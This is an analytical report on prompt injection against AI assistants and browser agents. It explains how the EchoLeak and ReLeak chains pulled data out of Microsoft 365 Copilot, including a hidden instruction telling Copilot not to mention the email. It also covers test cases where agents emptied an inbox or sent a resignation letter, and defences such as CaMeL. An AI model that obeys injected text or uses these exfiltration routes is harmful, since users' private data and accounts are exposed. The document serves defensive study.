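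Researchers describe EchoLeak as a "zero-click" flaw because the employee never had to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to use Copilot, though. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the email stayed in the inbox until an ordinary question led Copilot to retrieve it.

### Timeline, severity and exploitation

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and then fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its research on 11 June. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, who called the five-month wait "on the (very) high side". He said the fix was slow partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain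 the problem to them.

Copilot stayed in service during the repair, unlike Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Aim Security's customer FAQ, *EchoLeak*, Copilot's default settings very likely left organisations at risk.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), both rated the loss of confidentiality as serious and agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the user. Only Microsoft counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk that an attacker could alter data. Microsoft's score seems fairer, since a flaw in the assistant exposed files and messages that belonged to other services.

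Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before any customers were affected. Three days after the disclosure, the US government's cybersecurity agency recorded no exploitation. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft holds the service's logs. A victim would probably have noticed nothing, because Aim's test email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.

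### How each boundary failed

Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that the flaw combined the three elements of his "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out.

| Boundary | Safeguard | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text | Classifier for injected instructions | Microsoft | The email read like a normal business request and got through |
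| Strangers' text | Option to ignore outside email | Customer | By default, Copilot read outside email |
| Private data | Access rights and sensitivity labels | Customer set them, Microsoft enforced them | Copilot used the employee's own access, as designed |
| Route out | Filter that removed outside links from answers | Microsoft | The filter missed some forms of link |
| Route out | Browser rule listing approved sources of content | Microsoft | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on |

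No safeguard malfunctioned at the private-data stage. Copilot had permission to read the files on the employee's behalf, and the software could not detect that someone else had requested them. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history, fetched files, and the names of the user and the organisation.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection that someone turned into actual data theft from a production system. Willison disagrees and describes it as an extended version of a leak that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Aim's narrower claim, which is easier to defend, is that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product that needed no particular behaviour from the user and put no limits on what could leak. The link filter and the browser rule were there to stop this technique, so Microsoft knew about it.

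### What a stronger model would have changed

A more resistant model would have been less likely to follow the email. In the public hijacking competition that CAISI described, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 employees, and each email has an independent 0.5% chance of working. About five would work, and the chance of at least one success would be:

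1 - 0.995^1000 = 99.3%

With a model ten times easier to mislead, about 50 attempts would work. The better model protects 45 more employees, but the company almost certainly suffers a leak with either model. The attempts would not actually be independent, since identical emails might fail on everybody, but an attacker can vary the wording.

Blocking the route by which data leaves Copilot prevents every leak through that route, whichever model Copilot uses. The model's resistance to injected instructions still matters because a misled Copilot could give the employee a false answer.

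Gruss said a lasting fix could come from models that better separate instructions from data, or from compulsory guardrails in the applications built on them. For EchoLeak, only the guardrails were available. Neither OpenAI nor customers could repair Copilot's link filter or browser rule. Customers could have set Copilot to ignore outside email, but it would have been much less useful without access to messages from clients and suppliers.

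Customers may not be able to detect such an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. The attack sent data out from ChatGPT's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers could have seen nothing unusual. The researchers who found it reported that it worked every time in repeated tests.

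Reddy and Gujral argue that Microsoft could have blocked EchoLeak by strictly separating outside text from trusted text. One version of their proposal marks outside text and instructs the model never to obey it. This resembles Spotlighting, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost no protection against adaptive attacks, so it might not have stopped the attack. Their other suggestion, keeping outside emails away from internal files, would be more reliable, but employees could no longer ask Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with the internal budget. Designs that track where data came from try to avoid this tradeoff between security and usefulness.

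### Microsoft's layers of defence

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It distinguishes "probabilistic" defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from "deterministic" ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails.

The probabilistic layers act on the injection itself. Microsoft writes system prompts to limit injections and uses Spotlighting, a technique it developed. It trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When the classifier detects an attack, the application must block the text or respond in some other way, and the customer's security team can receive an alert. To test defences of this kind, Microsoft ran a public contest with more than 800 participants and released over 370,000 of their prompts.

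The deterministic layers limit what an injection can achieve. A customer can label sensitive files and set a policy that prevents Copilot from summarising them. Microsoft also blocks specific ways of leaking data. It fixed a leak through images after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported it, and later stopped Copilot from generating certain untrusted links.

User approval adds protection in cases that neither approach covers well. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the employee has to approve and send it. The software can guarantee that nothing goes out without a click, but the employee may not read the draft carefully.

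Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and says it doesn't rely on blocking every injection. This approach is sensible and matches Microsoft's advice to other builders to assume that indirect injections will happen and design systems to contain them. But a deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule covers. Copilot's browser rule presumably worked as written when it allowed a request to an approved Microsoft service. The weakness was that the service would contact an outside address for anyone who asked.

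The problem recurred in 2026. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three new zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot for the network security firm Cato Networks. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had documented that the sandbox for running code blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the chains between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks that used them.

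*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team found EchoLeak and now concludes that "too little progress has been made". That is a little harsh, since an attacker still had to find new routes. However, Microsoft said in 2025 that it deals with the whole class of a reported problem, including variants, and three more ways to get data out of the same product suggest that it didn't do so here. A list of approved destinations protects data only if nothing on the list can pass the data on, and each new Copilot feature can change that.

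### Borrowing "shared responsibility" from cloud computing

When companies began to rent computing from cloud providers, they were often unsure who was responsible for a breach. The industry responded by dividing the work, so that the provider secures the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. A customer that rents bare servers has much more to secure than one that subscribes to a finished application.

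Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. Its author works for a company whose researchers reported flaws in several AI tools, and says vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were not their problem. The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but regarded prompt injections and user errors as out of scope. The article doesn't name the vendors or the flaws, so readers can't judge how reasonable the replies were.

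The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes a more detailed proposal in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party. Cisco lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon among CoSAI's founding members, so the firms whose duties the framework describes helped to create the coalition.

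CoSAI's own example is close to EchoLeak. A prompt injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability as follows:

- **The model provider** answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- **The platform provider** answers for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another.
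- **The application developer** answers for guardrails, input checks and controls on access to data.
- **The deploying organisation** answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may read, and responding to incidents.

CoSAI lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as a finished application and holds the developer of such an application accountable for the documents it retrieves. By that rule, Microsoft became responsible for the attacker's email once Copilot retrieved it. If a customer had built the same assistant on rented infrastructure, the customer would have been responsible.

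This result is useful but depends on how one categorises the product. Security Boulevard puts "copilots" in the platform category, where vendor and customer share responsibility for security. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is also hard to apply to access. The developer is accountable for access controls and the customer for deciding what the assistant may read, so if Copilot reads too much, each can blame the other. One of CoSAI's tables makes the model provider accountable for content filtering, although the filters that failed in EchoLeak belonged to the application.

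The comparison with cloud computing works best for labels and permissions. A customer that leaves a storage folder open to the public can reliably fix that mistake with one setting. But no setting makes a language model separate instructions from data, so a customer can avoid that weakness only by keeping strangers' text or private data away from the assistant. It would be unfair to call it a configuration error when a company uses Copilot as advertised.

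CoSAI leaves the consequences for a party that fails in its duties to regulation, contracts and company policy. A buyer could use its framework to write a contract. Requiring the model provider to document known weaknesses would be particularly helpful, because the EU's minimum list of information for builders doesn't include results of attack tests.

### When a vendor declines a report

Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaking data or taking an action the user didn't intend. EchoLeak met this standard, as did several flaws reported in 2026. Microsoft patched Reprompt, a one-click attack on Copilot, in January, though the Cloud Security Alliance says it did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft also patched two vulnerability chains that the security firm Varonis found. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot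 Vulnerability Chain* reports that Microsoft rated the first as critical, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft fixed the second, CoSnitch, on its servers.

Microsoft rejected four other reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell, including ones on extracting the system prompt and running commands inside Copilot's sandbox. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's reply that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", and TecnetOne describes the argument that followed over whether they were real threats or known limitations of language models. Microsoft's decision was defensible by its own criterion, since a system prompt isn't a customer's data and a command inside a sealed sandbox shouldn't affect anyone else.

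Judging reports one at a time is a problem because attackers combine weaknesses. SearchLeak combined three that were not very worrying separately. Running commands in a sandbox is harmless only if the sandbox contains them, and ReLeak showed that Copilot's sandbox did not always do so. Nothing indicates that Russell had found the same weakness, but a vendor that closes such a report should at least record it as a possible step in a longer attack.

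In February 2026, the security firm LayerX reported that one Google Calendar event could let an attacker run code on a computer with Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Claude to other programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* says LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and estimated that it could affect more than 10,000 users. Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", as quoted in Filae's *On the Threat Model* (2026), because the product is a local development tool that runs in the user's own environment.

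CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody disputed the facts, but people disagreed about whether vendors should ship locked-down products or companies' security chiefs should change the settings. Geordie AI, which sells oversight tools for agents, supports part of Anthropic's case, noting that Claude Desktop can't run code as installed and that users must have enabled and configured both the calendar connection and a tool that runs commands. But it adds that these extensions run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's privileges.

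Anthropic has accepted other reports about the same product line. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that in 2025 Anthropic's bounty programme rated injection flaws in three extensions as high severity. Those flaws were in specific extensions Anthropic had published, whereas LayerX's attack depended on a combination the user had chosen.

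When Tenable reported an injection in GitHub Copilot Chat in 2025, the vendor replied that the existing Workspace Trust feature should prevent it and that it was therefore not a security issue, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. By contrast, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* blames the vendor for a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. It says that a design decision in Anthropic's official software kits lets attackers run commands, and that developers who build on those kits take on the flaw without knowing it.

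A fair test in these cases is whether the customer could have recognised the danger and removed it without giving up the product's main use. Customers could not have done so with EchoLeak, so Microsoft was responsible for fixing it. The calendar attack is a closer case, because a user could remove one of the two extensions and keep the other. But the user would first have to realise that a calendar reader and a tool for running commands, each reasonable alone, are dangerous together. Anthropic was much better placed to foresee this, and it could have made Claude ask for confirmation before running any command after reading a calendar entry.

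## Browser agents whose maker also built the model

In EchoLeak, one company had trained the model and another had built the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic sell browser agents built on their own models, so each is both model developer and application builder. When someone finds an attack on the product, such a company can retrain the model as well as change the software around it, and it can't blame a model supplier. It also designs many of the tests customers use to judge the product.

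OpenAI's agent is a mode of its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Anthropic's agent, launched in 2025 as Claude for Chrome, is an extension for Google Chrome.

### What the agent can read and do

In agent mode, Atlas views pages, clicks and types just as its user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). If the user is signed in to an email account, a shop and an employer's files, the agent can act in all three. Anything it reads may contain instructions from a stranger. OpenAI lists ordinary web pages, emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts as possible sources. Anthropic also lists advertisements and scripts that load with the page.

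Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading the user's data on another. An agent weakens that separation, because it can read a stranger's forum post and then open the user's inbox, where its actions look like the user's own.

Permission limits also reduce the product's usefulness more here than in the earlier cases. A builder can remove a hiring tool's access to email and still have a product to sell, but a browser agent that can't click or type is of little use.

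Both firms have described successful attacks. In one of Anthropic's early tests, reported in eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, Claude read a fake email with instructions to delete all messages "for security reasons" and emptied the inbox without asking. In OpenAI's demonstration, the inbox already contains a malicious email when the user asks for an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

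### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI found the resignation attack using a language model it had trained to attack its own agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on a task containing that injection. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection and can repeat the process several times before committing to a final version. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacking model more likely to use strategies that worked.

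OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because it is often clear only at the end of a long task whether an attack has succeeded. Most earlier automated attackers sought simple results, such as a particular phrase in the output or a single wrong tool call. OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

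OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritising attacks that still succeed, and uses the records of those attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. It repeats this cycle, and intends to include techniques that it sees real attackers using. In December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent.

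Only a company that, like OpenAI, makes both the agent and its model can run the whole cycle, because the automated attacker reads reasoning that OpenAI doesn't disclose to users. An outside builder could automate attacks on its own product, but it would have less information and couldn't retrain the model to the same extent.

Anthropic's method is similar. During training, it puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. Classifiers then scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context for commands in hidden text, altered images or deceptive buttons, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. Anthropic emphasises human testers more than OpenAI does, and says they consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. This is compatible with OpenAI's experience, because a program that finds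 some attacks people missed can still miss many that people would find.

An agent trained this way against one attacker may mainly learn to resist that attacker. Image classifiers had the same problem, as Nasr and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI can reduce it by continuing to improve the attacker, but an outsider with a different idea may still succeed. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, says in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* that reinforcement learning helps a firm adapt to attackers but is only part of defending against them.

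OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that the admission raised doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

OpenAI's post gives no attack success rate from before or after the December update, so readers can't tell from it how much the update helped. BusinessGhana reports that the updated agent detected the demonstration attack and warned the user, but that a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. The demonstration is a static test with a single attack, and an agent should at least be able to block an attack it has just been trained against.

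### What Anthropic measured in Chrome

Anthropic has published more numbers. In the pilot of its browser extension, it let users restrict Claude to particular websites, required confirmation for actions such as purchases, and blocked some categories of site, including financial services. eWeek reports that these measures cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. New safeguards cut the success rate of browser-specific attacks, such as malicious code hidden in form fields, from 35.7% to zero.

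Those results did not hold up well against a stronger test, whose results Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The test used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No added safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
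| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards from the extension's launch hardly helped Opus 4.5 and stopped less than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sonnet 4. In the pilot's test, they had stopped about half. The two tests used different attacks, so the difference shows how much a safeguard's apparent value depends on the attacker. It doesn't prove that the safeguards got worse with time.

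The improved safeguards made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4, the oldest model in the table, was safer with them than Opus 4.5 was without them. With the improved safeguards on, the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance, since each figure comes from only about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

These rates are per attempt, so they understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would become about 76% over 100 attempts. The true figure is probably lower, but Anthropic's chart doesn't show how many environments the attacker eventually broke. Anthropic says that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

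### System card figures from 2026

Anthropic reported further progress during 2026. According to VentureBeat, its February system card for Opus 4.6 broke down the results by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards.

In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection, including in browsers. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser test scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can therefore resist prompt injection well and still comply too often with malicious users.

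OpenAI later began to publish similar kinds of figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card that summer. Direct attacks through the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Two secondary accounts, ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), report the same pattern in the later GPT-6 models.

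| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injections, as given by ctsd | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections, as given by ctsd | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections, as given by Cross | 2.87% |
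| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | Direct injections | 0.01% |

Gray Swan is a security firm that runs public attack competitions and tests models for developers. Both companies have released newer models since these tests, so the figures in the table describe those models' predecessors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, is dated 17 November.

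The figure for direct attacks is nearly irrelevant to a browser agent, because it measures resistance to instructions typed into the conversation, normally by the person the agent is supposed to obey. The dangerous instructions come from web pages and emails. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, about 2.9% of these indirect attacks would succeed, compared with 0.01% of direct ones.

### Why the figures don't add up to a ranking

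The table gives Opus 5 three different attack success rates, 0%, 2.0% and 4.8%. They could all be right, because the tests differ. Browser scenarios are only one kind of injection test, and Anthropic trains specifically for them. Gray Swan counts successes after 15 attempts, while Anthropic's Chrome figures from 2025 counted individual attempts. On ctsd's figures, which at least set the two models side by side, GPT-6 Astra's rate is less than twice that of Opus 5. Comparing the 0% for Opus 5 with the 8.5% for Astra would instead make it look as if Anthropic had solved the problem and OpenAI hadn't.

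The two OpenAI models are hard to compare for the same reason. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate is about a third of GPT-6 Astra's, but we can't tell from the headline numbers whether Sol is more resistant or OpenAI changed the test between September and October.

Safeguards also make comparison harder. In Chrome, Opus 4.5 failed 8.0% of the time without the classifiers and 1.4% of the time with them. A buyer of the extension needs the 1.4% figure, while someone comparing models needs the 8.0% figure and has to check that the rival's figure also excludes safeguards.

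Grading can change too. Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading mistakes in one of Gray Swan's benchmarks before publishing results for an earlier Claude model. The correction was right, but results from before and after it shouldn't be plotted together.

Opus 5's record of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, by the same rule that applies to a provider's clean test under the EU ban. The result is very good, and attackers who rely on familiar techniques will probably find the product frustrating. But Anthropic still tells users of the extension that it "carries inherent risks" and that prompt injection is the biggest risk facing such tools, although The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers.

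### What outside attackers found

Public competitions bring in people who don't share the firm's assumptions. AI CERTs reports that participants in a large 2025 competition made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents and got the agents to violate their policies more than 60,000 times. That is about one success in 30 attempts, and attackers typically needed between 10 and 100 queries to succeed.

In the later competition that CAISI described, the most resistant model did much better than that. Some of the difference is surely progress, but some also reflects what the organisers asked people to do, because the first contest counted any broken policy and the second counted hijacked agents.

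These competitions mostly test models inside simulated applications. They don't test Atlas or Anthropic's extension with every product safeguard running, so they can show that a model is easy to mislead, but not that the finished browser is. The firms' own tests can cover the real product, but the firm chooses the attacker, and Google DeepMind's experiment with groups of attacking agents showed how much that choice matters.

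In a more useful test, an outside team would get the finished browser, a fixed number of attempts and test accounts with realistic permissions. The firm would publish the share of tasks in which the team's attacks succeeded, with and without safeguards. It could keep the working attacks private until it had fixed the weaknesses.

### Laboratory success and recorded harm

People attacked Atlas as soon as they had access to it. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that several social media users had shared examples of successful injections, including one that worked through the clipboard. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

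These demonstrations used a real product, so they are stronger evidence than tests on a simulated inbox. But the deleted emails and the resignation letter came from the firms' own tests, which didn't show that a criminal had stolen anything.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The estimate may help a company decide how much to spend on defence, but it doesn't measure how often breaches happen. It also isn't specific to browser agents, and the loss from a single user's emptied inbox would be very different from the loss from a corporate data breach.

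The harm from attacks depends on how often agents encounter malicious pages as well as on the attack success rate, and the first number is missing. Suppose a browser agent's users visit 500 million pages a day through it, and one page in 10,000 contains an injection that could work on the agent. The agent then encounters 50,000 attacks a day, and at a success rate of 1.4%, about 700 succeed. If only one page in a million contains such an injection, about seven succeed at the same rate.

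The firms could supply some of this evidence. OpenAI says its automated systems continuously scan for and block injection attempts, so it could publish how many it blocks, on what kinds of site, and how many reports of harm it has confirmed. These figures would omit undetected attacks, but they would still be more useful than OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts about browser safety, neither of which gives the number of real users who encountered an attack or were harmed by one.

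The small number of known victims is weak evidence that browser agents are safe. Criminals may still find ordinary phishing easier. Victims may also not notice attacks, because when an agent forwards a document from the user's own account, the record looks as if the user sent it.

### What a confirmation prompt asks of the user

Both firms make their agents ask before some consequential actions. OpenAI gives the examples of completing a purchase and sending an email, and tells users to check that the action is correct and that any information shared is appropriate. Atlas also has a "logged-out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and "Watch Mode" keeps the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites.

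A confirmation prompt works well when the user can see the problem in it. Almost anyone who saw a resignation letter addressed to their chief executive would refuse to send it. But if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and an injection changes the account number, the prompt shows a payment the user expected. To catch the error, the user would have to open the original invoice and compare the numbers, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

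Frequent prompts also get people into the habit of approving them. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in a year is malicious, the user has to notice it among about 7,300. Neither firm reports in its post how often users catch a malicious request, which determines how much protection the prompt provides.

Some harmful actions may never trigger a confirmation request. The firms say their agents ask the user before making purchases, sending emails or publishing content, but an agent can also leak data by opening a web address that contains it. Asking the user to approve every page would make the agent unusable.

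OpenAI also advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they give an injection more room to influence the agent. The advice is sound and fits what Ma and colleagues found about narrowly defined tasks. But one of the main reasons to want such an agent is to have it handle an inbox unsupervised. Following the advice therefore means giving up part of the product, and users who ignore it take on a risk that OpenAI understands much better than they do.

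It is fair to ask users to confirm rare and important actions if the prompt shows everything they need to judge each one. But confirmations are a poor substitute for limits that the firm can enforce itself. When Anthropic blocked financial sites during its pilot, a tired user could not approve a bank transfer by mistake, though the block also made the agent less useful.

### What other builders do and don't inherit

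A builder that rents a model from either firm to make its own browser agent gets whatever resistance the developer has trained into that model. This resistance is valuable because the builder could hardly produce it alone. But OpenAI put its December training into a version of the model made for the Atlas agent, so a builder needs to check whether the model it rents has had the same training.

The rest of the protection comes largely from the product. Anthropic's improved safeguards for Chrome reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A builder that uses the same model without equivalent safeguards should plan around the 8.0% figure. It should also ask the developer which classifiers, if any, run on its traffic.

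A model's name can hide such differences. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards concern misuse and wouldn't stop an agent from forwarding a customer's email, but the difference shows why a test result needs to specify the whole configuration.

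The builder is also responsible for approvals. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes guidance for builders whose system prompts contain approval rules, but such a rule is only an instruction to the model, and an injection may override it. The builder should make the software block important actions until the user clicks to approve them, even if the model fails to follow the rule.

The builder also lacks the developer's view of attacks across millions of users. It can log its own traffic and report suspicious pages, but it may learn of a new attack technique only after the developer has updated its browser.

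Most builders have one advantage over Atlas's maker, because their products need to do much less. An agent that files expense claims might need only three websites and a fixed list of forms, and it might never need to send email. Its builder can block everything else, and hardly any customers would notice.

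## CaMeL, an application design that contains prompt injection

An application builder can limit an expense agent to three websites listed in advance, but can't do the same for a general assistant, because its users might ask for anything. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, instead fixes the permitted steps for each request before any model reads untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume that injected text will sometimes fool a model, so they restrict what can happen next. The design leaves the model unchanged, so an application builder can use it with a third-party model without the developer's help.

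### Two models, an interpreter, labels and rules

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the quarantined model can still return a false value. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and the quarantined model reports the attacker's email address as Bob's, the assistant will send the document to the attacker.

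CaMeL keeps both models and adds checks on the values that pass between them:

- **The planning model** reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the program's steps return.
- **The quarantined model** pulls facts out of untrusted text and returns them in a set format, such as an email address. It can't call tools.
- **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls.
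- **Labels** record where each value came from and who may read it. A value that the program derives from other values inherits their restrictions.
- **Rules** are small functions that the interpreter runs before each tool call. A rule looks at the tool, the values going into it and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

### A document for Bob

Willison reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper. The user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to include an instruction for any reader to use the attacker's address. The document is a budget that only the user and Bob may read, and the builder's rule lets the assistant send a document only to people who may already read it.

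| Step in the plan | Result | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Open the latest meeting notes | The notes, including the false instruction | Source: a file that other people can edit |
| Quarantined model finds the document's name | "Budget" | Source: the notes |
| Quarantined model finds Bob's address | The attacker's address | Source: the notes |
| Fetch the document | The budget | Sources: the user's drive and a name taken from the notes. Readers: the user and Bob |
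| Send the document to the address | The rule refuses | The address belongs to nobody on the list of readers |

The planning model wrote all five steps before the interpreter opened the notes. If the notes had also contained an instruction to delete the user's files, the files would have been safe because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't delete anything. The false address did get into the program, and only the rule stopped the interpreter from sending the budget there. The interpreter can then stop, or ask the user whether to send it to an unfamiliar address.

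The rule doesn't check whether the address is Bob's. Without an attack, Bob's true address also comes from the notes, and the email is sent because Bob may read the budget. If the builder had instead accepted only addresses that the user typed or saved, the rule would have blocked this legitimate request too. If the attacker had changed the document's name instead of the address, Bob would have received the wrong document, provided he had permission to read it.

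### The guarantee and its assumptions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must all belong to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Text that the agent reads later may determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but can't add a new one. The interpreter also applies the builder's rules to every call.

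Unlike the detectors that failed against adaptive attackers, CaMeL can offer this guarantee for prompt injection as a class, including attacks that nobody has written yet, because it doesn't rely on a model to recognise them.

CaMeL rests on several assumptions. The user's request must be free of injected text, so a user who pastes in a paragraph from a malicious web page exposes the planning model to the attack. The tool descriptions must be trustworthy, the interpreter must attach the right labels, and the rules must match what the user would want. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, consider the trust in the user's request a serious gap for companies and suggest screening requests for suspicious links and phrases. Such a filter would have the usual weaknesses, but it would only have to catch attacks that users include by accident.

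### What injected text can still do

An attacker can still falsify content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. An injection could likewise make a summary of a supplier's contract leave out the penalty clause, and the user would have no reason to suspect it. Data can also leak through links in the answer on the screen, as it did in EchoLeak, unless the builder treats those links as a route for data to leave the system and applies rules to them.

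**Badly written rules** undo much of CaMeL's protection. Willison quotes the designers' admission that users must specify and maintain security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system, so he doubts ordinary users will manage. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. They propose three levels of checking: read-only actions on open data go through after a basic check, changes within the user's own files may need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions get the full checks and several approvals.

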